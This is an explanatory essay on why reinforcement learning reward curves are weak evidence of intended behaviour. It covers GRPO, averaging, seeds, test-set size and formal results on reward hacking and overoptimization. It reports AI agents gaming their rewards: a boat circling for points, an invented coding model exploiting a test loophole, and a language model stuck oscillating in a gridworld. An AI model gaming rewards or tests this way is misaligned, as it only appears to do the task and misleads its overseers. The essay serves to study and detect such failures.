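# Reading reward curves alongside behaviour when training reinforcement learning agents

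## What a reward curve records

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program called the agent acts in a game, a simulator or a conversation. A scoring rule gives it points, called reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers usually monitor training with a reward curve, which plots the agent's average score against the amount of training. They draw the same plot for a simulated robot learning to walk and for a large language model learning to solve maths problems. A rising curve shows that training is raising the score, but it is much weaker evidence that the agent does what its designers intended.

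OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, December 2016) describes the best-known example, an agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Human players understand the goal as finishing the course quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing, assuming that the score would reflect finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats, went the wrong way up the track and never finished the race, its score averaged 20 percent higher than that of human players.

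The post contains no reward curve, but most of its shape can be inferred from the description. The curve would have started low, climbed as the boat learned to steer into targets, crossed the human average and ended about a fifth above it, which would have looked like a successful run. Circling earned more than any normal completion of the course could, so an agent that had learned to race properly would have produced a lower curve. The training algorithm did not malfunction. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward, meaning points given along the way to make a task easier to learn, and explains that these points changed the best available policy to going in circles. Researchers now call it reward hacking when an agent earns high training reward through behaviour its designers did not intend.

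### States, episodes and returns

At each step the agent receives a state, which describes its situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward, which may be zero or negative. For the boat, the state includes the positions of boats and targets, and the actions are steering commands. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Today this is almost always a neural network, and training adjusts its numerical parameters. An episode, or rollout, is one complete attempt at the task, including every state, action and reward, and its return is the total reward. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text written so far, each action adds a token (a word or part of one), and the reward often comes only when the answer is complete. Engineers save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, at intervals during training so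 that they can run earlier versions later.

The training reward is the score the algorithm uses to update the policy, and the intended goal is what the designers want done. In CoastRunners, the training reward was points and the intended goal was finishing the race.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, built small test environments that deliberately separate the reward function the agent sees from a performance function, hidden from it, that scores what the designers want. One is a miniature boat race on a five-by-five grid, and *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) gives the rules. The agent loses 1 point for every move. Four tiles on a square track carry arrows pointing clockwise, and the agent gains 3 points for entering one in the direction of its arrow.

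A full lap takes eight moves and crosses four arrows, for a return of 12 − 8 = 4. An agent that steps on and off a single arrow tile for eight moves also enters an arrow correctly four times, so it earns the same return. Only the lapping agent makes progress, but the two agents' rewards stay within a few points of each other over episodes of any length, so no reward curve can distinguish them.

An agent trained only on the visible reward discovers the shuffle unaided, according to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*. Leike and colleagues ran two standard learning algorithms of the time, A2C and Rainbow, on their environments. Both learned to raise the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden measure wherever it differed from that reward. Language models can fall into the same loop without any training on the game. In *Reward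 Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave several models a text version, and in one episode GPT-5-mini settled into moving back and forth between two cells after step 36. A few steps later, it noted the oscillation in its written reasoning but carried on. Another model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps.

### How a point on the curve comes about

The line on the screen is the end of a short chain of arithmetic:

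1. The training program runs the current policy for a batch of episodes.
2. It adds up the rewards in each episode to get that episode's return.
3. It averages the returns.
4. Plotting software may smooth the average against earlier ones.
5. The software draws the result above the current training step.

The finished plot seldom shows the choices made at each stage. Stable-Baselines3, a widely used training library, averages reward over the last 100 episodes by default, according to its *Logger* guide. The guide's sample printout comes from a run with 19 iterations and 77,824 steps, or 4,096 steps per iteration. Episodes lasted 200 steps, so 100 of them take 20,000 steps, or nearly five iterations. Because the policy changes at every iteration, the average blends results from about five successive policies. The same printout lists a mean reward of −227 from training and −157 from separate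 evaluation episodes. Older policies in the window probably account for some of that gap, and the random actions agents take to explore may account for more.

Smoothing adds further lag. Weights & Biases, a service many teams use for these plots, uses an exponential moving average as its default smoothing method, with an adjustable strength between 0 and 1. In the simplest version of that method, a strength of 0.9 makes each new point on the line nine-tenths the previous point and one-tenth the new value. If the true average drops from 0.8 to 0.2 in one step, the line is at 0.74 on the first point after the drop and still at about 0.41 on the tenth.

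The meaning of "reward" on the vertical axis varies. For language models, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* reports a weighted sum of the user's scoring functions, averaged over attempts. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, the guide to another training framework, describes a logged reward that the software divides by episode length. It warns that this makes the reward "hard to read as real performance" and recommends watching the success rate. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, counting them for less when they compute an update. Leike and colleagues note that their agents discount rewards although the environments do not. A plot of undiscounted totals then shows a slightly different quantity from the one the algorithm optimises.

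### The update behind the curve

A large family of training algorithms, the policy-gradient methods, uses returns directly. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a chapter on policy optimisation in its Spinning Up tutorial, derives the simplest member of the family. Combining its batch estimate with the step that changes the parameters gives one formula:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})\, R(\tau_i)$$

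Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, α for the step size and N for the number of episodes in the batch. $\pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$ is the probability that the policy gives to the action it took at step t of episode i, and the gradient in front of it is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. The update pushes up the probability of every action in an episode in proportion to $R(\tau_i)$, the return of the whole episode.

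If all returns are positive, this rule pushes up the probability of every action taken, and pushes harder for those with higher returns. That works on average but is noisy, so practical versions subtract a baseline, an estimate of what the policy would normally earn from that state. The result is the advantage, the amount by which an action did better or worse than usual. OpenAI's tutorial proves that subtracting the baseline leaves the expected update unchanged and reports that it reduces the noise in practice. Adding ten points to every episode's return therefore raises the curve by ten but doesn't change the expected update.

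### Scoring attempts against each other

For language models a popular way of getting the baseline is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced for training on maths problems. An earlier method, PPO, trains a second network to predict returns, typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO drops that network. It has the policy answer the same question several times (64 times in *DeepSeekMath*) and compares the answers with one another. If the attempts in a group score $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, the advantage of attempt i is

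$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

and every token in the attempt receives that same value. The full method also limits how far one update can move the policy, and it charges a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the one it started as. PPO for language models usually takes this penalty out of the reward. GRPO puts it in a separate term, so a "reward" curve may or may not have the penalty inside it.

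Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, explains that a score needs a comparison because 0.7 could be a very good result on a hard question or a poor one on an easy question. Verma gives the example of four attempts at a maths question that score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5, and every score lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The two correct attempts get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the two wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. The update then makes the text of the correct attempts more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely.

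The curve plots 0.5 for this group, and that figure appears nowhere in the advantages. The update works on differences between attempts and the curve shows their level, as a few other groups make plain:

| Scores of the four attempts | Average, which the curve plots | Advantages, which drive the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 10, 9, 9, 10 | 9.5 | +1, −1, −1, +1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
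| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

verl-omni's *Training Metrics* notes that a group whose attempts all score the same contributes nothing to learning, "regardless of absolute reward". This makes flat curves hard to interpret. When scoring is pass or fail, an improving model gets more of its easy questions right on every attempt and keeps failing the hardest ones on every attempt, so fewer groups have mixed scores. Verma warns that the resulting plateau looks like a model that has finished learning, when the signal has run out. Verma also nearly stopped training a 32-billion-parameter model that was still learning, because seventy percent of steps showed zero reward. Those steps came from questions that every attempt got wrong, and the model was learning steadily on the remaining steps. Hugging Face's software logs the share of samples whose group scores have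 no spread alongside the average reward, which helps a reader check for both mistakes.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the subtler effect of weighting questions unequally according to their difficulty, as Liu and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, leaves the division out. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) later showed that, for a question with pass rate p and large groups, GRPO in effect increases 2 arcsin √p, whereas the curve plots p, averaged over questions. Suppose an update raises one question's pass rate from 1 to 2 percent and lowers another's from 50 to 46. The average pass rate falls from 25.5 to 24 percent, but the sum of the arcsine terms rises slightly. It is therefore only approximately true that training with standard GRPO increases the plotted number.

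### Reward as a training signal and as evidence

Reward is the quantity that training increases, and people also use it to judge whether the agent is behaving well. The sample program in OpenAI's tutorial uses it both ways. At the end of each episode, the program adds up the rewards and stores the sum in two lists, one that weights the update and one that records returns for measurement. The tutorial also says that the loss, the number most machine-learning practitioners watch, is meaningless here and that "you should only care about average return". That is sound advice for checking whether the optimiser is working. OpenAI's racing benchmark went further and treated points as a measure of racing.

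Using a score to train an agent makes the score worse evidence about that agent. A high score is evidence that a boat is racing well only if boats that race badly seldom score high. That was a fair assumption among human players of CoastRunners, because nearly all of them try to finish. Training makes it unsafe, because the algorithm reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, whether that is a route through the lagoon or a route to the finish line. If training succeeds, the score will be high either way. In the miniature boat race, the lapping agent and the shuffling agent earn the same reward, so nobody can tell from the reward which of them is on the track.

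How much evidence the training reward still provides depends on how many unintended routes to a high score exist and how easily training can reach them. Often the intended ability improves along with the reward. After GRPO training on questions in the style of two English maths benchmarks, the model in *DeepSeekMath* also improved from 84.6 to 88.8 percent on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside its reinforcement learning data. Because no update used CMATH, the result kept the evidential value that the training reward had lost. In contrast, when Çağatan and Zhao trained models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters directly on gridworld rewards, the visible reward rose and the gap between it and the hidden measure widened.

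### Two senses of "optimisation target"

Writers often call reward the agent's optimisation target, a phrase that can mean two things. It can mean the quantity the training algorithm increases, which is a fact about the update formula. It can also mean what the trained agent itself aims at, which is a claim about how the finished policy chooses its actions. Published descriptions easily mix the two meanings. OpenAI's post describes the boat as "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals", and Leike and colleagues write that in the classical framework "the agent's objective is to maximize" cumulative reward.

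The formulas support only the claim about training. Return appears in the update, where it scales the changes to the parameters. The policy takes in a state and outputs an action, and it need not contain any representation of reward. With its parameters frozen, the scoring switched off and the picture on the screen unchanged, the boat should keep circling. It might be pursuing points, it might be pursuing targets regardless of points, or it might have no real aim and have learned only a chain of steering responses that keeps it in the lagoon. Researchers disagree about how often training produces agents that aim at reward itself, and the reward curve can't resolve this because it would look the same in all three cases. Telling them apart would require a change to the game, such as leaving the targets where they are, moving the points somewhere else in plain view, and watching where the boat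 goes.

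## What averaging hides

Every step in turning an agent's rewards into a curve discards information, including summing rewards over an episode, averaging over episodes, tasks or training runs, and smoothing the line. Better statistics can recover some of this information from the stored rewards, but the curve also lacks information that the rewards never contained.

### Steps and episodes

An episode's total reward doesn't show how the agent earned it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples from simulated robots. Swimmer should learn to propel itself through a water-like fluid, but it can earn a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. Hopper should learn to hop forward, but it gets a bonus for every step it survives, so an agent that merely stays up for the full thousand steps earns about a thousand. DDPG, one of the algorithms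 they tested, did this. In both cases the reward curve can climb and level off as it would for a successful agent, so Henderson and colleagues recommend that researchers show the learned policy in action as well as its returns.

Averaging reward over episodes merges attempts that scored the same for different reasons. Suppose a language model attempts 100 programming tasks and earns a reward of 1 whenever its code passes the tests. The tests have a loophole, and the model finds it partway through training.

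| | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions (reward 1) | 80 | 60 |
| Loophole exploits (reward 1) | 0 | 30 |
| Failures (reward 0) | 20 | 10 |
| Mean reward | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Mean reward rose while honest success fell by a quarter. The reward curve plots the combined share of honest solutions and exploits, so at a mean reward of 0.90 the honest share can be anywhere from 0 to 90 percent. GRPO cannot distinguish the two either, because an honest solution and an exploit in the same group get the same score and therefore the same advantage.

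No statistic computed from the rewards alone would reveal the loophole, because the later checkpoint produces ninety 1s and ten 0s, exactly what a model with 90 honest solutions would produce. The average of the worst 20 attempts, a simple check on bad outcomes, improves from 0 to 0.5. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls a failure structural when no function of the available signals can detect it, and incidental when a monitor that nobody has installed would catch it. By that definition, the loophole is structural for a team that stores only rewards, but incidental for a team that also stores the code, since someone could read the attempts and sort them. The paper also cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of a system's outputs fell by a factor of 6.5.

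### The mix of tasks

An average over tasks can change because the policy changed or because the mix of tasks did. If a model solves 90 percent of easy questions and 30 percent of hard ones, it averages 0.60 on a batch with equal numbers of each and 0.78 on a batch with four easy questions for every hard one.

*BenchEvolver* (2026) plots reward for three sets of training problems, and the curves start at different heights because the sets differ in difficulty. The run on the original, easier problems starts high and soon levels off, while the run on harder, machine-generated variants starts lowest and keeps rising. Comparing the heights of these curves would tell us little about which model was better.

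Difficulty can also change during a run. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares ordinary GRPO with three methods that give the model varying amounts of guidance from a teacher. More guidance makes a question easier and raises the expected reward, so the training curve partly reflects how much help the model gets. All four methods reached broadly similar scores by step 1,200 when tested on the same problems without guidance.

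A pooled average can stay the same while the scores in it change a lot. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained two branches of a multilingual model with GRPO from the same starting checkpoint. The branches had nearly identical average scores across benchmarks. But the second, which had extra training in Indian languages, scored 27 points higher than the first on one instruction-following test in those languages, 13 points lower on a programming benchmark and 14 points lower on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

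Even a single benchmark score can mix changes in answer format with changes in accuracy. The first branch gained about 35 points on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers the model should put in a box. The share of responses with a boxed answer rose from 55.2 to 91.6 percent, while accuracy among boxed answers rose only from 91.1 to 92.6 percent. Unboxed answers earned almost nothing at the start. Multiplying the increase in boxing by the initial accuracy gives (0.916 − 0.552) × 0.911, or about 33 points, which is 95 percent of the gain. Raj and colleagues point out that this does not establish whether the unboxed answers were correct, so it is unclear how much mathematics the model learned.

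The choice of benchmarks can change which method appears best. *DataFlex-RL* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ranked the same nine training configurations twice, once by six mostly mathematical benchmarks and once by twelve benchmarks balanced across maths, logic and science. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.33, so configurations that ranked higher on one tended to rank slightly lower on the other.

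### Dropped groups and uneven sampling

A group of attempts that all score the same gives GRPO no learning signal, so many training programs discard such groups and sample more questions until the batch is full. This is called dynamic sampling, and *Confucius3-Math* (2025) reports that it requires generating up to three to nine times more samples per batch. If the software plots the average reward after filtering, the curve's meaning also changes, because it leaves out the discarded groups.

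Suppose a model always solves 40 of 100 questions, solves another 40 half the time and never solves the other 20. Its pass rate is 60 percent. Only the middle group can give mixed scores, so a filter that keeps only questions with mixed scores would lower the reward curve to 50 percent, with no change in skill. If training then gets the model to always solve the middle 40 and to solve the last 20 half the time, its pass rate rises to 90 percent, but the filtered average stays at 50 percent.

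*ReNCE* (2026) uses a stricter rule. It keeps only questions on which at least half of the attempts are wrong, and permanently removes any question the model solves more than 80 percent of the time. With pass-or-fail scoring, the average over the kept questions cannot exceed 0.5, however capable the model becomes.

Filtering changes what the model trains on too. Raj and colleagues write the share of retained groups that come from task e as

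$$s_{\text{effective},e} \propto s_{\text{nominal},e}\; p_{\text{mixed},e}$$

where $s_{\text{nominal},e}$ is the task's planned share and $p_{\text{mixed},e}$ is the fraction of its groups with more than one score. Suppose two tasks each have a planned share of one half, and 20 percent of groups are mixed in the first and 80 percent in the second. The first then supplies only a fifth of the groups used for training. Its share rises as the model begins to solve it and falls again as the model masters it. Raj and colleagues could not reconstruct the real mixture of their own runs, because the logs did not identify the discarded groups.

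Other methods give difficult questions more attempts, which pulls the batch average down. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) gives the size of the effect:

$$(r_{\text{batch}} - r_{\text{prompt}})\,N_{\text{total}} = \mathrm{Cov}(N_x, r_x)$$

Here $r_{\text{batch}}$ is the average reward over all attempts, $r_{\text{prompt}}$ is the average over questions, $N_x$ is the number of attempts at question x and $r_x$ is their average reward. The equation balances only if the covariance is the sum over questions of $(N_x - \bar N)(r_x - \bar r)$, without the usual division by the number of questions. If a question with a pass rate of 0.9 gets 4 attempts and one with a pass rate of 0.1 gets 12, the average over questions is 0.50 but the batch average is 0.30. In *Reinforce-Ada*'s comparison of two sampling schemes, the average over questions was similar for both, but the batch average eventually fell under the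 more aggressive scheme.

### Repeating the same run

Training starts from random parameters and uses random exploration and random data order. A number called the seed starts the random-number generator, so changing it gives a different run of the same experiment. Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm, ten times on a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the reward curves in each group. The two average curves differed significantly in a standard statistical test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

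Both groups used the same algorithm with the same settings, so the difference was a false alarm, but a paper comparing two algorithms on five seeds each could have reported it as progress. The p-value deserves some caution, because the test covered the whole of training and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent, but the gap between the curves is clear without it. *How Many Random Seeds* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

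Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, responded with measures of spread and of bad outcomes. For spread they use the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For bad outcomes they borrow conditional value at risk from finance:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \mathbb{E}\left[X \mid X \le \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X)\right]$$

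VaR is the α-quantile, so with α = 0.05 the formula gives the average of the worst 5 percent of outcomes. Both measures are applied in three places.

| Where the variation occurs | Spread | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Over time in one run | Interquartile range of changes between evaluations, in a sliding window | CVaR of those changes, and of drawdown |
| Between training runs | Interquartile range across runs, after smoothing | CVaR of final scores |
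| Between episodes of a finished policy | Interquartile range of returns | CVaR of returns |

Drawdown is the current score minus the best score so far, so it shows a slow decline that no single step would show. Measuring changes between evaluations rather than raw scores keeps steady improvement from counting as instability.

Chan and colleagues compared five algorithms on simulated robots, with 30 runs per task. SAC and TD3 had about the same median performance, the best of the five, but SAC was more reliable on every measure taken during training. Both did relatively poorly on the reliability measures for finished policies. On 60 Atari games, Rainbow had better median performance than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) has since used such measures to compare reward functions instead of algorithms.

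The measures over time show brief changes that smoothing hides. If reward drops from 0.8 to 0.2 for one step and recovers, a five-step moving average dips only to 0.68. *BenchEvolver* smooths its curves over five steps, along with the shaded bands that mark one standard deviation. Each curve averages two runs, so before smoothing, the standard deviation at each step is calculated from only two values.

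### Averages that resist outliers

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the field had been misled by results from only a few runs. The team trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, with only two to three hours of play per game, then drew small subsets of runs to see what a typical paper might have reported. Median scores varied so much that a reliable comparison needed about 50 to 100 runs, while most papers had used three or five. The analysis suggested that the published ranking of two algorithms, DER and OTR, was probably the wrong way round.

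They recommend three tools for M tasks with N runs each, where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run n on task m:

- The interquartile mean sorts all M × N scores, drops the bottom and top quarters and averages the rest. An ordinary mean can depend on a single game: two algorithms scored above 50 on the James Bond game, on a scale where an average human scores 1. The median has the opposite weakness and does not change even if nearly half the tasks score zero.
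- A performance profile plots, for every threshold τ, the fraction of runs that score above it:

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of scores } x_{m,n} \text{ above } \tau}{MN}$$

- A stratified bootstrap interval estimates uncertainty by resampling. For each task separately, draw N runs at random with replacement, then compute the statistic on the combined sample. After many repetitions, the middle 95 percent of the results form the interval. Agarwal and colleagues found that this works well from about ten runs, whereas three runs give intervals that are too narrow.

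The interquartile mean is useful for judging which algorithm usually scores higher, but it is a poor guide to how badly a run can go because it drops the worst quarter of scores. It would stay the same if those scores went from poor to disastrous. A performance profile or CVaR would show the difference.

### Seeds in language-model training

In recent measurements for language models, the variation between training runs ranges from reassuringly small to alarmingly large. *MLToolBench* (2026) reports scores of 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 percent for three reinforcement learning runs of a 35-billion-parameter agent, all started from the same checkpoint. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) reports standard deviations of half a point or less over three seeds for a 32-billion-parameter model trained to write code, and 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. At the smaller size, the training set-ups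 ranked in the same order for every seed.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a model to reason in Greek. Three runs that differed only in their seed scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe that the pair had spent weeks interpreting. The mean, 73.8, describes none of the runs, since two agreed closely and one partly collapsed. The runs used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates worked examples, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

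How stable a result is across seeds also depends on what is measured. The model reasoned in Greek in all three Greek runs, whatever its accuracy. In *Why2Speak* (2026), by contrast, a behavioural measure called the dependence gap was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 for three seeds of the same reward objective, so even its sign depended on the seed. The unit also affects how large the variation looks. *Beyond Success Rates* (2026), which covers agents that learn to reach goals from recorded data, describes its seed variance of 0.001 to 0.006 as small. But variance is in squared units, so for success rates between 0 and 1 those figures correspond to standard deviations of roughly 3 to 8 percentage points.

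The spread between runs determines how many are necessary. To detect a true difference Δ between two methods, when runs of one method have standard deviation σ, each method needs about

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

runs. Setting the two z values to 1.96 and 0.84 gives a 5 percent rate of false alarms and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference. Verma measured a σ of about 5 points, which implies 16 runs per method to establish a 5-point gain, 44 for a 3-point gain and 99 for a 2-point gain. With the half-point spread of the 32-billion-parameter coding runs, the formula gives a single run for the 2-point gain. A one-seed result may therefore be sound or worthless, and readers cannot tell which until someone has repeated a similar run.

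Few teams can afford many repeats, but Liang and colleagues trained 13 configurations of a 7-billion-parameter model with 12 seeds each, for a total of 156 runs. Ordinary GRPO improved average accuracy by 7.76 points over the untrained model. None of eight methods for selecting or reweighting the training attempts clearly improved on ordinary GRPO, and the spread of average scores was only 0.97 points.

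### How many test items a comparison needs

Testing a checkpoint on too few questions adds another source of error, and its size is easy to derive. Score each item 1 for a pass, which has probability p, and 0 for a fail. The average score is p. The average squared score is also p, since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, so the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging n independent items divides the variance by n. About 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, which gives

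$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when p is one half:

| Test items | 95% margin at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 36 | ±16.3 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 500 | ±4.4 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Verma originally chose checkpoints of a search agent using about 36 questions from each dataset. One checkpoint scored 66.7 percent on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and 41.7 percent on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6 and 35.0 percent. Both drops are well within the margin of error for 36 questions. Lower scores were also to be expected, because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky checkpoints.

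Comparing two checkpoints is harder than measuring one, since both scores contain error. Suppose the true success rates are 50 and 55 percent and each checkpoint answers its own random set of questions. The worse checkpoint comes out ahead about a third of the time with 36 questions each, and about 6 percent of the time with 500. If the true rates are only two points apart, the worse checkpoint still comes out ahead about a quarter of the time with 500 questions. Giving both checkpoints the same questions helps, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel.

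The formula assumes independent items, but sixteen attempts at one question give less information than one attempt at each of sixteen questions. It also doesn't account for differences in how people run the test. Verma has two evaluations of one checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, that average 30.8 and 23.1 percent. Chance in the choice of questions doesn't readily explain a gap this large, and Verma has not determined whether it comes from the data, the way the software extracted answers, or something else.

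The same arithmetic applies to the 100 programming attempts. If the two checkpoints faced separate random samples of tasks, the 10-point rise in mean reward, from 0.80 to 0.90, barely exceeds its margin of error of 9.8 points. The 20-point fall in honest solutions, from 80 to 60, is well above its margin of 12.4 points. Reading and sorting the attempts would therefore have given firmer evidence of the decline than the curve gave of the improvement.

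## How reward and the intended goal come apart during training

Theory shows that almost any imperfect training reward can rise while performance on the intended goal falls, as honest success did in the invented programming run. In experiments, this performance often improves along with the reward for a while and then gets worse, sometimes abruptly, although many imperfect rewards do no visible harm.

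### When a split is possible

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave reward hacking its first formal definition. They imagine a true reward that scores the intended goal perfectly, alongside the training reward. Write $J_{\text{train}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ for the average return of a policy π under each. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

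$$J_{\text{train}}(\pi) < J_{\text{train}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

Switching from one policy, π, to another, π′, can raise the training reward while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, meaning that a change of policy that raises the training reward never lowers the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. Suppose the training reward gives 1 point for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and none for the kitchen. If the robot's policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, this reward is unhackable, because any list that scores higher in training is worth at least as much to the owner. A training reward that gives a point only for the attic is hackable, because cleaning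 just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner.

Even the safe version fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing averages 0.5 on both the training reward and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen gets a training reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Replacing the kitchen robot with the attic robot therefore raises the training reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

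Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. If policies can choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same return. The proof rests on the fact that average return is a weighted sum:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

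Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is how often policy $\pi$ does so, with later visits discounted. Each reward's return rises fastest in one direction in the space of these visit counts. Unless the directions for the training reward and the intended reward coincide, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. This remains true among nearly optimal policies, or nearly deterministic ones, because those sets still allow small changes in every direction.

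The theorem establishes that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or how much damage it would do. Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". The definition is also symmetric, so it includes policies that score badly in training but very well on the true reward. They give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to happen in training.

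The theorem also assumes that a policy can change its behaviour in each state independently. A neural network with fewer parameters than the environment has states cannot do that, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. For a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that useful unhackable pairs always exist as long as the policies do not all behave alike. A team choosing among ten checkpoints has a finite set, but only measurement can establish whether the training reward ranks them sensibly. Skalse and colleagues therefore recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting and validating the policy before deploying it.

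### Why the goal often improves first

Training usually helps at first, even though some harmful change is nearly always available. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski and colleagues, 2023) offers a geometric explanation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises. The possible visit counts form a solid with flat faces. The best policies for the two rewards diverge once training has pushed the agent onto a face where the rewards conflict.

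For example, an agent divides its time between activities A and B, starting with no time on either. For each unit of time, the training reward is 2 for A and 1 for B, while the true reward is 1 for A and 2 for B. The agent follows the steepest increase in training reward, so it increases its time on A twice as fast as its time on B.

| | Time on A | Time on B | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
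| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| End of training | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Both rewards rise while the agent still has idle time to use. After that, the agent can earn more only by moving time from B to A, and each unit of time moved adds 1 to the training reward and subtracts 1 from the true reward. If the designers had valued A and B according to the weights in the training reward, the reward curve would look the same, but the true reward would rise to the end. So the reward curve alone cannot show when the true reward peaked, or whether it peaked at all.

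### Measuring the rise and fall

For chat models, the training reward often comes from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Checking a reward model throughout training would take many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those labels, and then used the smaller models to train policies. They never used the gold model's scores to update a policy, so those scores gave them a held-out measure they could take at any point.

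As training went on, the score from the smaller reward model kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and KL is the KL divergence from that policy. The constant a sets the size of the early gains, and b sets how quickly they fade. Without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of training steps, so d, its square root, grew roughly in proportion to the steps. A plot of R against d therefore has much the same shape as a plot of gold score against training steps.

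To find the peak, set the slope to zero:

$$R'(d) = a - b\ln d - b = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln d = \frac{a}{b} - 1$$

The gain returns to zero when ln d = a/b. That is e times the distance of the peak, or about 7.4 times its KL. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at ln d = 1:

| KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.31 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.36 (peak) |
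| 16 | 4 | 1.23 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.98 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 0 |
| 100 | 10 | −1.51 |

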